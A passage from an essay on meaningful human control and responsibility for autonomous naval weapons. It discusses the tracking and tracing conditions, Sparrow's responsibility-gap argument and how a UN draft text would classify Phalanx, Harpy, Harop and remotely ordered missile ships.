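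The four standards would agree much more often if the order lasted half an hour. They disagree more over a long period without contact because it then matters whether the order is judged when the commander gives it or when the missile launches.

### Control without a hand on the trigger

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, propose two conditions for control to be meaningful. The first, "tracking", requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The second, "tracing", requires that what the system does be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold him or her responsible.

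In this account, the system includes the people and their procedures as well as the machine. When the Phalanx gun on the frigate Jarrett fired at chaff and hit the battleship Missouri, the presence of a friendly ship behind the chaff was a strong reason to hold fire. Tracking failed because the gun could not respond to that reason and nobody aboard had switched it off. Tracing may still have succeeded, if whoever left the gun on automatic knew that it might shoot at chaff.

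The Gettysburg failed differently, because its missiles went where the captain sent them. But his watch team did not know that the identification system was faulty, so he probably did not understand the limits of his own ship's information. A person's approval was therefore not enough for tracing. By the same reasoning, an automatic gun could meet both conditions if its crew knew its faults and used it only where those faults did not matter.

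The account identifies problems that counting humans in the loop would miss, but it is difficult to turn into a rule. An admiral, a captain and a programmer may have conflicting reasons, and a navy cannot determine from the theory alone whose should prevail. Responsiveness is also a matter of degree. A lawyer can more easily check whether a permission to fire expired after 20 minutes than whether a weapon responded well enough to the reasons against firing.

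### If nobody is to blame

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that for some autonomous weapons, nobody would satisfy anything like the tracing condition. His premise is that a war is fought justly only if somebody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He considers three candidates for blame if a machine that learns from experience decides to bomb soldiers who have surrendered.

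The programmers may have warned that the machine could attack the wrong targets, and a machine that learns will do things they could not predict. The commander who sent it accepted a risk, as with any weapon. But Sparrow argues that if the machine really chooses its own targets, it is unfair to blame the commander for a choice he or she neither made nor could foresee. The machine made the choice, but it cannot suffer, so nobody can meaningfully punish it. Since none of the three can properly be held responsible, Sparrow concludes that using such a machine is wrong. He compares it to sending child soldiers into battle, because they too act for themselves without being fully responsible.

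The usual reply relies on command responsibility. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, military commanders can be guilty of crimes by forces under their control if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. They do not have to pull a trigger or predict the exact crime. On this view, commanders should be responsible for a robot just as they are for a reckless platoon.

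But the rule requires a subordinate who has committed a crime, and a machine cannot commit one. A better reply is that releasing the weapon is the commander's own act. A commander who sends a drone into a strait full of ferries, knowing that it cannot tell a ferry from a landing ship, has launched an indiscriminate attack. A programmer who hid a known fault or an official who approved the weapon on the basis of poor tests could also be responsible, because their choices, like the commander's, can be examined.

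This reply closes most of the gap for the weapons that navies have or plan today. Phalanx, for example, runs on fixed rules, so a commander can know roughly what will set it off. The reply does not cover a mistake that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, and Sparrow's argument is strongest there. Such mistakes also happen without autonomous weapons. People made every important decision aboard the Vincennes, yet the Pentagon disciplined nobody. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the dead, without admitting liability. A state can compensate people when no individual deserves blame, though for many relatives money will not replace a judgment about who did wrong.

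Navies also dismiss captains for faults that are not crimes, as happened to the captain of the Gettysburg. They could apply the same strict standard to whoever controls a robotic vessel, so that someone would answer for every vessel. The danger is that this person becomes what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. The December draft said that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines", but that does not settle Sparrow's question of whom it would be fair to punish.

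### The text applied to three weapons

Before the group adopted its text, In den Bosch put on record the group's understanding that whether a system fits the description of an autonomous weapon depends on what it can do, whatever its purpose or primary function. The text makes much the same distinction as Directive 3000.09. A weapon can fall outside the description if the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined a "specific group of targets" for it, but giving it only a class of targets is not enough.

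On this reading, the shipboard gun Phalanx is a lethal autonomous weapon system, because in automatic mode it can select and fire at a target by itself. Its defensive purpose makes no difference, and leaving it in manual mode probably would not change its status. If "identify" meant recognising an object for what it is, the crudest weapons would be exempt from the rules. A government might still rely on that meaning to argue that Phalanx never identifies anything, since it reacts only to speed and course.

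Being covered does not make the gun unlawful. Its short range, its small magazine and the sailors aboard who can switch it off would satisfy most of the measures in the December draft, though a crew would still have to think about what lies behind the target. On a USV, there would be no sailors aboard to switch the gun off, so the navy would need a link, a timer or both.

Harpy, a loitering munition, falls within the description because it picks the particular radar itself. It does fairly well against the December measures. It flies for a few hours and can attack only once, and air-defence radars are military by nature, so it could also meet the Red Cross's stricter rule. The remaining weakness is that it doesn't account for what is next to the radar. If a warship ties up beside a passenger terminal, its emissions still match and the munition would still attack. The commander has to consider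 that possibility before launch and shorten the flight or shrink the area to allow for it.

The Harop that the Dutch navy has bought is harder to classify. Its operator orders the attack, which suggests that a person has determined the specific target. If its software can also attack without that order, In den Bosch's test of capability suggests the opposite classification. He asked states to read the two sentences together and consistently, but this does not settle which prevails when a weapon has both modes.

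An uncrewed missile ship should fall outside the description of an autonomous weapon if every shot is ordered remotely. When a captain on a destroyer selects one frigate and the ship can fire only at a target it receives in this way, a person has determined the target. According to the United Nations transcript, one delegation argued that the essential question was who determined the target, and it was worried about a proposed addition that also mentioned the moment of engagement. The wording matters at sea because a vessel may wait half a minute until it is steady enough in the waves to launch, and it would be strange if that pause turned a remotely operated launcher into an autonomous weapon.

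The capability test could still cover the vessel if its builder installs software that can choose targets, even if the navy promises not to use it. A navy that wants to avoid this would have to leave the software out or lock it so that nobody can enable it during a mission. Outsiders would find this difficult to verify, because vessels with and without usable targeting software would look identical.

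A ship that fires on a remote captain's order also shows the limits of rules that apply only to autonomous weapons. The captain may have seconds to decide while looking at a label that software put on a drone's picture twenty minutes earlier. The laws of war still require reasonable precautions, but measures written for autonomous weapons would not apply to the order. In November, the Dutch peace organisation PAX made the related complaint that the experts had left out the use of AI to select targets.
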